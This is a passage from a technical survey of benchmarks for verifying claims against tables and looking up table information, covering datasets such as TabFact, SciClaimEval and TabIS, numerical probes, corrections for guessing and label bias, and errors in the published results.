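Mahendra and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the sentences as well as the numbers. They made ten versions of each of 500 arithmetic items by replacing the original numbers with different sets. When a model gave all ten versions of an item the same label, that label was usually wrong for all ten. These models are small, and their results don't predict how the leading models of late 2026 would perform, but the test shows why a benchmark needs the same sentence with different numbers. Without those versions, a model that gives a sentence the same label whatever its numbers can appear to be calculating.

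### Shortcuts in the wording

A model can sometimes predict the label without using the table, because people who write false sentences tend to use certain words, especially negations. Lu and colleagues found that 85 of the 100 refuted claims they examined in SciFact, an earlier text-based dataset, simply negated the original claim. A model trained on such data can learn that "not" usually means "refuted".

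To test whether a statement's wording gives away its label, researchers train a classifier on the statements and labels without the tables. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the wording. On TabFact, a classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 50.5%, close to chance, so the ban on simple negations seems to have worked. But the same kind of model scored only 50.4% when it was also given the table as a bare string of cells, so a better classifier might have found cues in the wording that this one missed.

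InfoTabs has a clear problem. With three labels, the chance level is 33.3%, but a classifier without the tables reached 63.5% on α1. Another classifier, which got a random table in place of the right one, reached 65.1%. Gupta and colleagues recommend using this second score as the baseline, which changes how good the model with the best overall results looks:

| Test set | Best model | Same task with the wrong tables | Difference |
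|---|---|---|---|
| α1 | 75.1% | 65.1% | 10.0 points |
| α2 | 69.0% | 52.6% | 16.5 points |
| α3 | 64.6% | 50.2% | 14.4 points |

The model did best on α1, but having the right table also helped least there. Even on α2, the classifiers without the right table scored well above chance, probably in part because the experts had left the neutral sentences unchanged. Many of those sentences are about things no infobox would contain.

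*SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) creates unsupported claims by changing the evidence instead of the sentence. Annotators took claims from 180 scientific papers and edited the table or figure behind each one so that it no longer supported the claim. Most claims appear twice, once with the original evidence and once with the altered version. A model that goes only by the wording gives both copies the same label, so it gets exactly one right.

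The paired design allows a stricter score, pair accuracy, which is the share of claims for which a model gets both copies right. Random guessing gives 25%, and ignoring the evidence gives 0%. LLaVA-Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a pair accuracy of only 1.8%, so it nearly always gave both copies the same label. Its macro-F1 of 48.4% alone would have looked like random guessing. Akhtar and colleagues' label-flipping probes use the same idea with an altered sentence.

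### Scores from 2019 to 2026

The first models to attempt these datasets did far worse than people. The table shows the best result on the test data in each original study (accuracy for TabFact and InfoTabs, macro-F1 for the others):

| Dataset | Year | Chance level | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact, small test set | 2019 | 50% | 68.9% | 92.1% |
| InfoTabs, α3 | 2020 | 33% | 64.9% | 79.3% |
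| SciTab, two labels | 2023 | 50% | 78.2% | 92.4% |
| SciTab, three labels | 2023 | 33% | 64.8% | 84.7% |
| SciClaimEval, tables in the test set | 2026 | 50% | 81.7% | 87.9% |

The InfoTabs figure is slightly above the 64.6% given earlier because another version of the model did best on α3. The best model on SciClaimEval, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 85.4% on the tables in the development set, a separate part of the data that researchers can use while building a system. The human scores for the scientific datasets are rough because a single annotator judged only 40 and 60 claims for SciTab, and two people judged only 45 for the tables in SciClaimEval.

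On TabFact, the early models got about 79% of the simple statements right but only 58% of the complex ones. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) still evaluates models on the harder half of the dataset. However, the statements and labels have been online since 2019, so recent models may have been trained on them (contamination).

GPT-4 had the best scores on SciTab in 2023, but it did worse when "not enough information" was added as a third label, because it often judged unverifiable claims to be supported or refuted. InstructGPT often chose "not enough information" for claims that the table supported or refuted. Later results on SciTab are hard to interpret. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, had an accuracy of 55% with two labels, which is near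 chance, even with written reasoning. GPT-4o scored 90% on the paper's own set of machine-learning claims, although it had written those claims itself, which may have helped. Its low SciTab score is therefore more likely due to a difference in prompting or scoring than to a lack of ability. In the same study, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 70% on SciTab after training on only 350 examples.

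Small models still do badly when they must choose among three labels. In *GLEAN* (2026), DeBERTa-v3 labeled 30.1% of SciTab's claims correctly. About 29% of the claims have the label "not enough information", so always choosing that label would give nearly the same score.

The strongest models are now close to the human score on SciClaimEval's tables. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on SciClaimEval's development set. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B labeled 87.3% of the table claims correctly, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (87.1%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (86.3%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (85.5%). With 482 table claims, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences are too small to rank these four models reliably.

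The same team also reports pair accuracies of over 98% on the hidden test set, but these rely on the dataset's rule that when a claim appears twice, one copy must be supported and the other refuted. The team compared a model's confidence in the two copies and labelled the one with the higher confidence "supported". This raised the pair accuracy of a group of three models from about 72% to 93.5% on the development set, without changing the models. Someone checking a real paper has only one version of the table, so the figure of about 87% is a better guide to how a model would do.

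Hidden information about the labels can also leak into a result by accident. Bao and colleagues first measured a pair accuracy of 99.4% for Claude Fable 5, but then found that their software had used the pairing information. The corrected accuracy, for tables and figures together, was 74.4%. Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels, which the organizers confirmed in the three clearest cases.

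### What a correct label shows

The format makes answers easy to score, because a program can check a one-word label without having to decide whether "72.0" matches "72". Researchers can also produce thousands of test items with little effort by changing numbers in sentences, since they know in advance what each new label should be.

The main weakness is that a model can reach the right label by a wrong calculation, or by none. Chen and colleagues found a striking case in one of their own systems, which translated each statement into a small program and ran it on the table. They checked 100 statements by hand. The system had correctly matched the names and numbers in 58% of them to the table, and its search then found a correct program for 51% of those. It therefore had a correct program available for at most about 30% of statements, yet it labeled 65% correctly. Guessing on all the others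 would produce just this result:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65.

More generally, suppose a model works out a share *k* of the items correctly and guesses the rest among *m* labels. Its accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*, which gives

*k* = (*a* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*).

With two labels, a model that works out 74% of the items and guesses the rest would score 87% on average, because half of its guesses would be right. Real models don't separate so cleanly into calculating and guessing, but this estimate shows how much of a two-label score could come from luck.

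Some correct labels are also better evidence of a correct calculation than others. Suppose a model calculates the fall in South's revenue by dividing 8 by 72 instead of 80, and gets 11%. It will still correctly reject "South's revenue fell by 25%", as it would after almost any other miscalculation, and correctly accept "South's revenue fell by more than 5%". Only a statement with the exact figure, "South's revenue fell by 10%", is likely to expose the mistake. Accepting a correct exact figure is therefore better evidence of a correct calculation than rejecting a false one, unless the model tends to accept everything. There is some evidence of this bias. When the models of Bao and colleagues gave both copies of a claim the same label, it was "supported" about twice as often as "refuted".

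A wrong label doesn't show why the model failed. Lu and colleagues had a model write Python programs to check SciTab claims and examined 50 of its failures. In half of them, the program used the wrong cells. Another 22% came from ambiguous claims, and only 20% came from calculation errors, mostly because of how Python handles decimals.

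## Testing one skill at a time by changing a number

Suppose a model correctly accepts the statement "South earned 72 million dollars in 2025". It may have read the right cell, or it may accept almost anything. If it also accepts "South earned seventy-two million dollars" and rejects "South earned ninety million dollars", the second explanation becomes less likely. Researchers alter an existing test item in one controlled way so that they can trace a change in accuracy to one skill. They call the altered items probes. Akhtar and colleagues devised their taxonomy of skills for an experiment of this kind, which used about 288,000 probes.

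### How the probes were made

The method has three steps:

1. **Select statements.** The researchers searched tabular NLI datasets for signal words. For scale they looked for units such as "hour" and "kilogram", and for sorting they looked for words such as "top" and "lowest". GPT-3.5 supplied pairs of opposites for comparison, such as "taller" and "shorter". For arithmetic, they used the statements made from TAT-QA.
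2. **Change something.** A label-preserving probe rewords the statement so that the correct label stays the same. A label-flipping probe changes it so that the correct label is reversed. With a counterfactual table, the statement stays as it was, but two or more cells of the table swap places, which also reverses the label.
3. **Compare.** Each model labels the originals and the probes, and the result is the change in its accuracy.

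A model that has the skill should do about equally well on the originals and on both kinds of probe. These are the main rules for changing a statement:

| Skill | Change that keeps the label | Change that reverses the label |
|---|---|---|
| Numeration | Digits become words, or words become digits | The same, but with a random number within 50% of the original |
| Number types | A date, ordinal, percentage or large number gets another format | A random date replaces the original |
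| Negative numbers | "-3" becomes "minus 3" | "-5 million" becomes "5 million" |
| Scale | 1.85 meters becomes 185 centimeters | 1.85 meters becomes 5.2 feet or 1.85 kilograms |
| Comparison | "After 2000" becomes "after 1995" | "After" becomes "before" |
| Approximation | The number is rounded, with "about" in front | – |
| Range | 37 becomes "between 31-43" | – |
| Sorting | – | "First quarter" becomes "third quarter" |
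| Arithmetic | – | A different number replaces the result |
| Word problems | – | Another number from the same column replaces the original |

For South's revenue of 72, the numeration rule would pick a random number between 36 and 108 and write it in words.

### Probes with doubtful labels

Rules like these can produce thousands of probes with little effort, but they don't always have the intended effect. For example, the statement "South earned more than 60 million dollars in 2025" is true because South earned 72 million. The numeration rule would replace 60 with a number between 30 and 90 and label the new statement false, but the statement would still be true for any number below 72, which is 70% of the range. The published rule doesn't exclude such sentences. Statements that were already false cause a similar problem, since a random number will hardly ever make them true.

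Some of the examples that Akhtar and colleagues print are faulty. One table gives Rafael Nadal's prize money as $116,111,561, and a probe meant to express the same amount has "$116.111561e-6". The "e-6" means "times 10⁻⁶", so this is about a hundredth of a cent. The correct form is 116.111561e6. The mistake appears in both the explanation of the rule and the list of examples, so it may also be in the data, which has 6,274 probes with scientific notation. If so, a model that reads the notation correctly would lose points.

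Another probe rewrites Nadal's birth date, 3 June 1986, as "03-06-1986", which most Americans would read as March 6. The film *Hulk*'s release date, "20-06-2003", can be read only one way because there is no twentieth month. Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, 132 are ambiguous in this format. The matching label-flipping probe gives the date as "15-01-1999". A model can reject that from the year alone, so this probe doesn't test whether the model understands the format.

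Signal words can also select the wrong sentences. For example, "in the first quarter of 2018" contains "first", but finding that quarter's figure requires no sorting. A model can also reject the claim that a tennis player has a height of 1.85 kilograms without reading the table, because height is not measured in kilograms. The study gives no error rate for the probes, so it is unclear how much these faults affected the results.

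### The 2023 results

The experiment covered ten models, all now superseded. Four had extra training on numbers (LUNA, NT5, PASTA and ReasTAP), three represented models for tables (TAPAS, TAPEX and DeBERTa), and three were large language models (Google's FlanT5 and PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5). The researchers fine-tuned the first seven on original statements. They tested the large language models with two solved examples in the prompt (few-shot) and with none (zero-shot).

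The table shows the published percentage changes for some of the models. Every column of figures except the first is for label-flipping probes.

| Model | Numeration, label kept | Numeration | Negative numbers | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | −0.3 | −38.9 | −64.8 | −58.6 | +63.4 |
| TAPEX | −7.8 | −43.3 | −97.0 | −95.5 | −80.2 |
| DeBERTa | −1.8 | +4.1 | −41.6 | −25.0 | +6.9 |
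| FlanT5, few-shot | +1.3 | −78.4 | −83.9 | −71.5 | −89.8 |
| FlanT5, zero-shot | −8.8 | +33.4 | +173.1 | +265.1 | −40.0 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | −0.5 | −37.8 | −63.6 | −60.3 | −60.2 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | +5.7 | +44.7 | +2.2 | +4.9 | −4.4 |
| PaLM 2, few-shot | −1.4 | −37.3 | −80.4 | −67.7 | −73.4 |
| PaLM 2, zero-shot | −3.1 | −46.5 | −78.4 | −65.0 | −75.9 |

The caption in the paper calls these figures an "accuracy difference (in %)", which sounds like percentage points. But accuracy can't rise by 265 points, since it can't exceed 100%. The figures must be relative changes:

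(accuracy on probes − accuracy on originals) / accuracy on originals.

The appendix confirms this. On arithmetic, few-shot FlanT5 fell from 78.92% to 22.45%, and zero-shot FlanT5 rose from 22.42% to 81.08%. The changes are similar in percentage points (56 down and 59 up), but in relative terms they are about −72% and +262%, close to the −71.53% and +265.07% in the main table. The relative gain is much larger because it is measured from a low starting score, whereas a relative loss cannot exceed 100%.

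The appendix and the main table don't always agree this closely. In the main table, DeBERTa gains 4.1% on numeration flips, but in the appendix its average accuracy falls from 61.9% to 43.7%. This may be because the researchers calculated the relative change for each dataset and then averaged those changes. If accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on one dataset and rose from 20% to 40% on another, the average relative change would be +25%, even though average accuracy fell from 50% to 40%.

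The paper also contains clear mistakes. The text reports a 0.28% improvement for LUNA on comparison flips, but the table shows a 0.28% loss. The text also gives the large models' average drop on word problems as 67.7%, but the six figures in the table average 57.3%. For ReasTAP on word problems, the table shows a gain of 116.17%, while the appendix shows a fall from 95.92% to 3.40%. The appendix is probably wrong, since some of its rows seem to have been mixed up. Its ReasTAP figures for scale give a gain of exactly 116.17%, and its figures for word problems match the table's entry for negative-number flips.

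### A model that always gives the same answer

A model can make a large gain on label-flipping probes without reasoning. If a test has 80 statements that the table entails and 20 that it contradicts, a model that always answers "contradict" gets 20% right. Once every label is flipped, the table contradicts 80 statements and entails 20, so the same model gets 80% right, a gain of 60 points, or 300%. A model that always answers "entail" would fall from 80% to 20%, a loss of 60 points, or 75%.

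FlanT5's arithmetic results are close to both of these. The simplest explanation is that FlanT5 mostly answered "contradict" when given no solved examples and "entail" when given two. Akhtar and colleagues count FlanT5 among the models with strong numerical skills, but acknowledge that large gains on flipped probes suggest a bias toward one label.

Adding the two accuracies together helps to separate bias from skill. Suppose each original has one flipped version with the opposite label. As in SciClaimEval, a model that ignores the change gets exactly one of the two right. If *b* is the share of pairs in which it gets both right and *w* the share in which it gets both wrong, then

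accuracy on originals + accuracy on flips = 2*b* + (1 − *b* − *w*) = 1 + *b* − *w*.

Any constant answer therefore gives a sum of exactly 100%, and random guessing gives about 100% on average. Only a model that takes the number into account can be well above that. For arithmetic, the appendix gives these figures:

| Model | Originals | Flips | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 95.9% | 4.3% | 0 |
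| DeBERTa | 58.0% | 43.5% | 2 |
| NT5 | 58.8% | 42.9% | 2 |
| FlanT5, few-shot | 78.9% | 22.5% | 1 |
| FlanT5, zero-shot | 22.4% | 81.1% | 4 |
| PaLM 2, zero-shot | 81.5% | 28.5% | 10 |
| PaLM 2, few-shot | 83.5% | 27.0% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 89.5% | 35.5% | 25 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 85.5% | 89.5% | 75 |

Zero-shot GPT-3.5 is the clear exception. If the probes pair up as assumed, it got both versions right at least 75% of the time. The published table lists this as a gain of only 4.9%, which looks much weaker than FlanT5's 265%. Adding two solved examples to the prompt made GPT-3.5 much worse at rejecting wrong results, apparently because the examples also pushed it toward answering "entail".

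### Memory and counterfactual tables

Akhtar and colleagues suggest memorization as another explanation for their results. A model may take Nadal's year of birth from its training data rather than from the table. Counterfactual tables can test this, because a model that relies on memorized facts should do worse when the table contradicts them.

For example, swapping the 150 and the 72 in the revenue table makes the statement "North earned more than South in 2025" false but leaves the column total correct. The 1,000 counterfactual items in the 2023 experiment came from an earlier dataset with swaps of this kind.

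Most of the models did better on the altered tables. TAPAS went from 60% to 86%, few-shot GPT-3.5 from 58% to 82%, and zero-shot PaLM 2 from 54% to 80%. Memorization would have had the opposite effect. Since the swaps also reverse the labels, a bias toward one label is a better explanation, and the researchers concluded the same about TAPAS and DeBERTa. The samples for the large models may have been small, though. GPT-3.5's percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 55, and PaLM 2's match whole numbers out of 65.

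There is better evidence of memorization in newer models. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, used a football database with real facts and made a second version in which they had changed, for example, players' citizenship, clubs' stadiums and countries' capitals. They wrote 214 question templates and used each one on both versions. The prompt told the models to use only the tables and to give a short answer with a brief explanation. The accuracies on the real and altered data were:

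| Model | One table | Several tables | Several tables with filtering, ordering or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98% / 100% | 95% / 89% | 95% / 89% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% / 100% | 95% / 85% | 77% / 58% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98% / 97% | 90% / 70% | 66% / 55% |

False facts hardly affected these models when they only had to read one row. The differences appeared when they had to combine tables. Wang and Liu also read explanations for answers that had changed, and many relied on real-world facts instead of the table.

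The size of the effect is less certain. The 19-point difference for GPT-5.4 Mini comes from 14 of 74 questions, and Gemini's 5-point difference comes from only four. The players and clubs in a question could also differ between the two versions, so one version may have been harder for other reasons. The researchers have not yet asked the questions without tables, which would show what each model remembers. They also have not systematically checked whether the wrong answers match the real facts.

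### What the probes say about the hierarchy

In the 2023 results, the kind of probe mattered at least as much as the level of the skill, so the results are weaker evidence than they first seem that higher skills build on lower ones. Rewriting a number in words made little difference to most models, while accuracy on arithmetic and sorting often fell sharply. But the numeration probes in that comparison keep their labels, whereas the arithmetic and sorting probes reverse them. Few-shot PaLM 2 lost 1.4% on numeration when the label stayed the same and 37.3% when it was reversed. It lost more on negative numbers, a first-level skill, than on arithmetic, a third-level skill, when labels were reversed (80.4% against 67.7%).

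Few-shot FlanT5, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got 92% to 94% of the original word problems right, but only 9% to 37% of the flipped ones. Their high scores on the originals may reflect little more than a tendency to answer "entail", so those scores don't refute the hierarchy either.

### Similar changes to claims in text

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2023 table probes on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), makes similar changes to real claims from fact-checking sources, but its evidence is written text, so the results don't show how well a model reads tables. Aarnes and Setty also criticize the 2023 study for having no accessible repository and giving incomplete details of its changes, which may be why nobody has repeated it.

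The researchers started with 260 true and 604 false claims and checked the altered versions by hand. They turned true claims into false ones but not the reverse, because a claim can be false for several reasons, so correcting one number may not make it true. They tested ten models, some both with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"). The table shows how often three of the models correctly labeled claims that were originally true, with no solved examples in the prompt. Gemini ran without thinking.

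| Change to the claim | Right label | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | 76% | 83% | 87% |
| Number raised by 10% and written in words | False | 86% | 84% | 69% |
| "About" and a wrong number | False | 94% | 95% | 88% |
| A range that excludes the number | False | 92% | 93% | 82% |
| A random number of the same length | False | 89% | 97% | 91% |
| A minus sign added to a percentage | False | 33% | 55% | 63% |
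| Each digit replaced by "#" | False | 20% | 26% | 11% |

The most dramatic results are in the last two rows. The abstract reports that leading proprietary systems lost up to 62% of their accuracy, which matches Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop of 62 points on claims with hidden digits when it was shown two solved examples. But hiding a number doesn't make a claim false. With three labels, most such claims would be neutral, and the models often treated the "#" signs as a blank to fill in from the evidence. They also tended to dismiss the added minus signs as typing errors, as many people would. Only 51 claims were of this kind.

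For the other four changes, GPT-5 rejected 86% to 94% of the false claims, but it also rejected 24% of the unaltered true ones. Adding two accuracies and subtracting 100 again allows for such a bias. Here the accuracies are for true claims with the number correctly written in words and for the versions with a wrong number. The result is 63 for GPT-5, 55 for Llama and 50 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini had the highest accuracy of any model on the correct versions (93%), but it also accepted many of the wrong ones.

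A wrong number can also be so close to the correct one that the label becomes debatable. In one altered claim, federal aid was more than $330,000 per COVID-19 case, but the figure in the evidence was roughly $300,000. Gemini treated the difference as minor and accepted the claim.

Aarnes and Setty then added to the prompt a warning that the numbers might not match and six short examples of false claims, all labelled "false". With thinking enabled, Qwen3 32B rejected 90% of the claims with a wrong number written in words, up from 78%. But it also accepted fewer of the correct versions, 78% instead of 85%. The sum of the two rates minus 100 rose only from 63 to 68, so more than half of the 12-point gain in rejections came from the model answering "false" more readily.

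Qwen3 used an average of 876 reasoning tokens when it was wrong and 397 when it was right, though harder claims may have led to both more reasoning and more errors. One claim gave a figure of 34,000 veterans, but the highest estimate in the evidence was 23,000. The model produced almost 7,000 tokens and mentioned the 23,000 figure 198 times. With the warning in the prompt, it rejected the claim in about 200 tokens.

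### Training on altered numbers

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, includes tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, a newer OpenAI model. It got 74% of the label-flipping probes right on average, which the researchers take as a sign that even leading models remain brittle. Hidden digits (17% correct) and added minus signs (39%) again lowered the average. The model was right about 90% of the time on the other four changes.

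They also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on ordinary claims without any altered numbers. The model correctly labeled 96% of the unaltered true claims and 97% of the false ones. But when changing a number made a true claim false, the model labeled it false only 9% of the time. An ordinary test would have made this model look almost perfect, even though its answers barely depended on the numbers.

Adding all six kinds of change to the training raised that 9% to 98%. Part of the gain came from learning the test's conventions, since the model got only 13% of the hidden-digit probes right when the researchers left hidden digits out of the training. But it probably also learned to compare numbers. On two other sets of claims, the training helped most where the altered number was within 25% of the original (about 8 points) and least where it was off by more than 100% (about 3 points). If the model had only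 learned to spot signs of editing, the training should have helped at least as much with the most conspicuous changes.

The improvement didn't carry over to changes in the evidence. VitaminC, another dataset, pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after a revision. In 5,227 of these pairs, only a number in the sentence differs. The original Qwen3 8B got both versions right for 84% of the pairs, but the model trained on altered claims did so for only 54%. For example, it accepted that a film with a gross of $24.9 million had "grossed more than $25 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, which was enough for the altered claims but not for claims that set a threshold.

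Training on VitaminC instead raised the share of correct pairs to 97%, but accuracy on the altered claims and their originals was 81%, compared with 98% for the model trained on those claims. A model trained on both datasets got 97% of the VitaminC pairs and 98% of the claims right.

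## Finding information in a table

Half of the faulty programs that Lu and colleagues examined used the wrong cells, so many errors that look like faulty reasoning start with misreading the table. Table information seeking means finding and stating what a table contains about a person, a thing or a region of the table that the user asks about. If someone asks what the revenue table shows about South, a good answer is that its revenue fell from 80 in 2024 to 72 in 2025.

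Every figure in that answer is already in a cell. Working out that revenue fell by 10% would be calculation, and choosing the revenue table from a folder of several hundred would be table retrieval. A chatbot that searches a company's files may have to choose the table, find the figures in it and calculate with them, and a mistake in any of these steps can make the answer wrong.

### Scoring written descriptions

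One test is to have a model describe a table and then check the description. In *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with four datasets. In two, a model had to state interesting facts about a table, and in the other two it had to answer a user's question in a full sentence. Human raters found that the table supported 90% of the facts GPT-4 wrote when given no solved examples, compared with 81% for the best older system trained specifically for this task.

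The automatic scores were less consistent. One of them, SP-Acc, translates a sentence into a query and runs it on the table. It scored GPT-4 at 43.2% and an older system based on GPT-2 at 43.6%, although the human raters accepted 90% of GPT-4's sentences and only 54% of the GPT-2 system's. TAPEX-Acc, a classifier trained on TabFact, scored them at 91.0% and 43.8%, much closer to the human ratings.

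Pang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables*, object mainly to text-overlap scores. Their example is a table of engines for the Audi A8, shown here in simplified form:

| Engine | Year | Type | Power | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 quattro | 1999 | V8 | 265 kW | 430 N·m |
| 6.0 | 2001 | W12 | 309 kW | 550 N·m |

The reference description lists the 4.2 quattro's engine at 265 kilowatts and 430 newton metres. GPT-3.5 described the engine correctly in its own words and got a BLEU score of 34.1 and a ROUGE score of 47.4. A fine-tuned model wrongly listed its power as 309 kilowatts, the figure for the W12 in the row below. That model still scored higher, with a BLEU score of 66.1 and a ROUGE score of 74.2, because its training had taught it the references' style.

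The objection is sound, but it applies less to the conclusions of Zhao and colleagues, who also used classifiers and human raters.

### How TabIS works

In TabIS, a benchmark by Pang and colleagues, a model chooses between two descriptions instead of writing its own. For the Audi table, it sees the table, the question "Based on the table, what information can you get about V8?", the correct reference and the wrong description. It answers with a letter, so nobody has to grade its wording.

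The correct options come from two existing datasets in which people had described selected cells. ToTTo has mostly simple tables from Wikipedia, and HiTab has hierarchical tables from statistical reports. The wrong options had to be false but tempting, and the researchers produced them in three steps:

1. A language model writes a wrong option for each item, by one of the methods in the table below.
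2. Three versions of GPT-3.5 answer every item twice, with the options in both orders. If most of the six answers are wrong, the item counts as hard.
3. People check the wrong options of hard items. If such an option turns out to be true, they rewrite it so that it is false.

| Method | How it produces a wrong option |
|---|---|
| Modify-Input | GPT-4 changes some of the selected cells and then describes the changed cells. |
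| Modify-Output | GPT-4 reads the correct description and writes a false one that mentions some of the same cells. |
| Exam-Judge | GPT-3.5 writes several descriptions and GPT-4 picks out the false ones. The one closest in length to the correct description becomes the wrong option. |

With Modify-Input, for example, GPT-4 might change South's 72 to 78 and write that revenue fell from 80 to 78. Exam-Judge produced the hardest items, perhaps because its wrong options are mistakes a model actually made. On these items, the twelve tested models averaged 59.2% for ToTTo and 50.6% for HiTab, and the HiTab score is about what guessing would give.

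Human annotators reviewed 410 items that models had seemed to fail and changed 193 of them, nearly half, because the items themselves were faulty.

TabIS has 7,375 test questions in three subsets. Questions in the basic subset name a person or thing, as in the Audi example. The second subset has almost the same items, but its questions use a position, such as "row 3", instead of a name. In the third, the right table comes with a misleading one, to imitate a search system that returns several similar tables. GPT-4 wrote the misleading tables with the same headers and some of the same cells, but otherwise different data.

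### Results for twelve models

All twelve models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Each model saw the table in Markdown, along with one solved example. These are the accuracies for six of them, in percent:

| Model | Average | Basic (ToTTo / HiTab) | By position (ToTTo / HiTab) | With second table (ToTTo / HiTab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 85.9 | 91.2 / 82.4 | 90.0 / 81.7 | 89.7 / 80.4 |
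| Tulu2 70B | 74.1 | 85.7 / 68.2 | 81.9 / 61.9 | 82.9 / 64.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73.8 | 85.6 / 66.6 | 81.3 / 65.1 | 79.4 / 64.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.6 | 80.6 / 65.6 | 80.8 / 62.7 | 76.2 / 57.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 61.9 | 70.0 / 56.9 | 67.8 / 54.3 | 67.4 / 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.7 | 53.6 / 47.8 | 53.1 / 48.8 | 52.3 / 48.6 |

Every model did worse on HiTab than on ToTTo. On the basic subset, the difference ranged from 5.8 points for Llama 2 7B, which scored close to chance on both, to 19.0 points for Gemini Pro. Pang and colleagues attribute this to HiTab's hierarchical headers. That is plausible, but HiTab's sentences also involve more comparisons and simple sums, so some of the difference may come from calculation.

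Asking by position lowered the scores only slightly, because a model that can't find row 3 can still search the table for the names and numbers in each option and check whether they belong together. The second table had little effect on GPT-4-turbo, but it lowered the scores of Mixtral, one of the best open models, by 4 points on ToTTo and 8 on HiTab.

An expert also examined a sample of hard items to find out what made them difficult:

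| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The wrong option has more detail, but some of it is false | 45.6% |
| The item requires a comparison or a simple calculation | 21.2% |
| The item requires common sense and an overall grasp of the table | 18.2% |
| The wrong option contains the value of a neighboring cell | 15.2% |

The Audi error belongs in the last row. The paper gives the sample size as 50, but these percentages match 15, 7, 6 and 5 items out of 33. With so few items and only one expert, the percentages are a rough guide at best.

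### Correcting for guessing and for faulty items

GPT-4-turbo's average of 85.9% looks high partly because random guessing gets half the questions right. The correction for guessing between two labels, *k* = 2*a* − 1, also works for two options. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy *a* is 0.859, so the share *k* of questions it answered without guessing is 2 × 0.859 − 1 = 0.718, or about 72%. The same correction gives 48% for Tulu2, the best open model, and 1% for Llama 2 7B. It doubles every difference between models, so the 12 points between GPT-4-turbo and Tulu2 become almost 24.

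The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick either option. In TabIS, the wrong options are meant to be attractive, so such a model may choose correctly less than half the time, and 72% would then be too low. But a model can reject a false description after finding a single wrong detail, which is easier than writing a correct description. So 72% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4-turbo would have answered correctly without options.

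Faulty items have the opposite effect and make good models look worse. Two experts checked 200 items from each dataset and found 94.1% of the ToTTo items and 92.5% of the HiTab items to be valid. A perfect reader would get all the valid ones right. On an invalid item where both descriptions are true, it could only guess, and where the reference is false and the other option true, it would always lose the point. Its expected score on ToTTo is therefore between

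0.941 and 0.941 + 0.059 / 2 = 0.9705,

or roughly 94% to 97%. For HiTab the range is 92.5% to about 96%. GPT-4-turbo's 91.2% on the basic ToTTo questions was thus only 3 to 6 points below the score of a perfect reader. Even this is approximate, since a check of 200 items has a margin of error of about 3 points.

Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that two options may be too few to challenge a strong model, that people who consult a table don't normally get options, and that using GPT-4 to write the wrong options may favor GPT models. One reason to expect this bias is that Exam-Judge used a wrong option only if GPT-4 had already recognized it as false. On ToTTo, GPT-4-turbo scored 14 points lower on Exam-Judge items than on Modify-Input items, while Gemini Pro scored 23 points lower and Mixtral 33. But GPT-4-turbo also had the highest scores on the options that people had rewritten, so the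 bias can't explain its whole lead.

### Looking up rows and columns by number

Because the options helped so much with position, Pang and colleagues made a separate test with six kinds of lookup. Some questions give only a number, such as "What are the contents of the cells in row 3?", while others give a cell and ask for its neighbor or the rest of its row or column. The wrong option usually comes from a nearby part of the table.

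| Lookup | GPT-4-turbo | Gemini Pro | Tulu2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell by row and column number | 50.2% | 50.7% | 50.6% |
| Row by number | 38.3% | 59.9% | 48.6% |
| Column by number | 82.4% | 46.2% | 54.8% |
| Cell next to a known cell | 72.7% | 51.3% | 67.1% |
| Row from a known cell | 74.7% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Column from a known cell | 78.3% | 72.9% | 54.5% |

Each kind has about 496 questions, so a model that guesses should score between 45.6% and 54.4% about 95% of the time. When the question gave a cell's row and column numbers, eleven of the twelve models scored within that range.

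GPT-4-turbo scored 38.3% on rows, which is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be bad luck. It probably numbered the rows differently from the answer key, for instance by counting the header as row 1. The wrong option is often the row directly above or below the correct one, so a model that is always off by one will tend to choose it. Columns don't have this numbering problem, and GPT-4-turbo scored 82.4% on them.

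Accuracy also varied with things that shouldn't matter. The models did better near the edges of a table than in the middle, and replacing the contents with random numbers or letters changed their accuracy by 3 to 19 points.

### Lookup by position in newer models

Later tests mostly require the model to write out the cell's contents, without answer options to help it. In *NeedleInATable*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked for the same kind of cell either by row and column number or with an ordinary question such as "What is the result on 20 August 1960". GPT-4o got 26.0% right when given the row and column numbers and 68.3% when asked an ordinary question. For DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, the figures were 65.9% and 81.0%.

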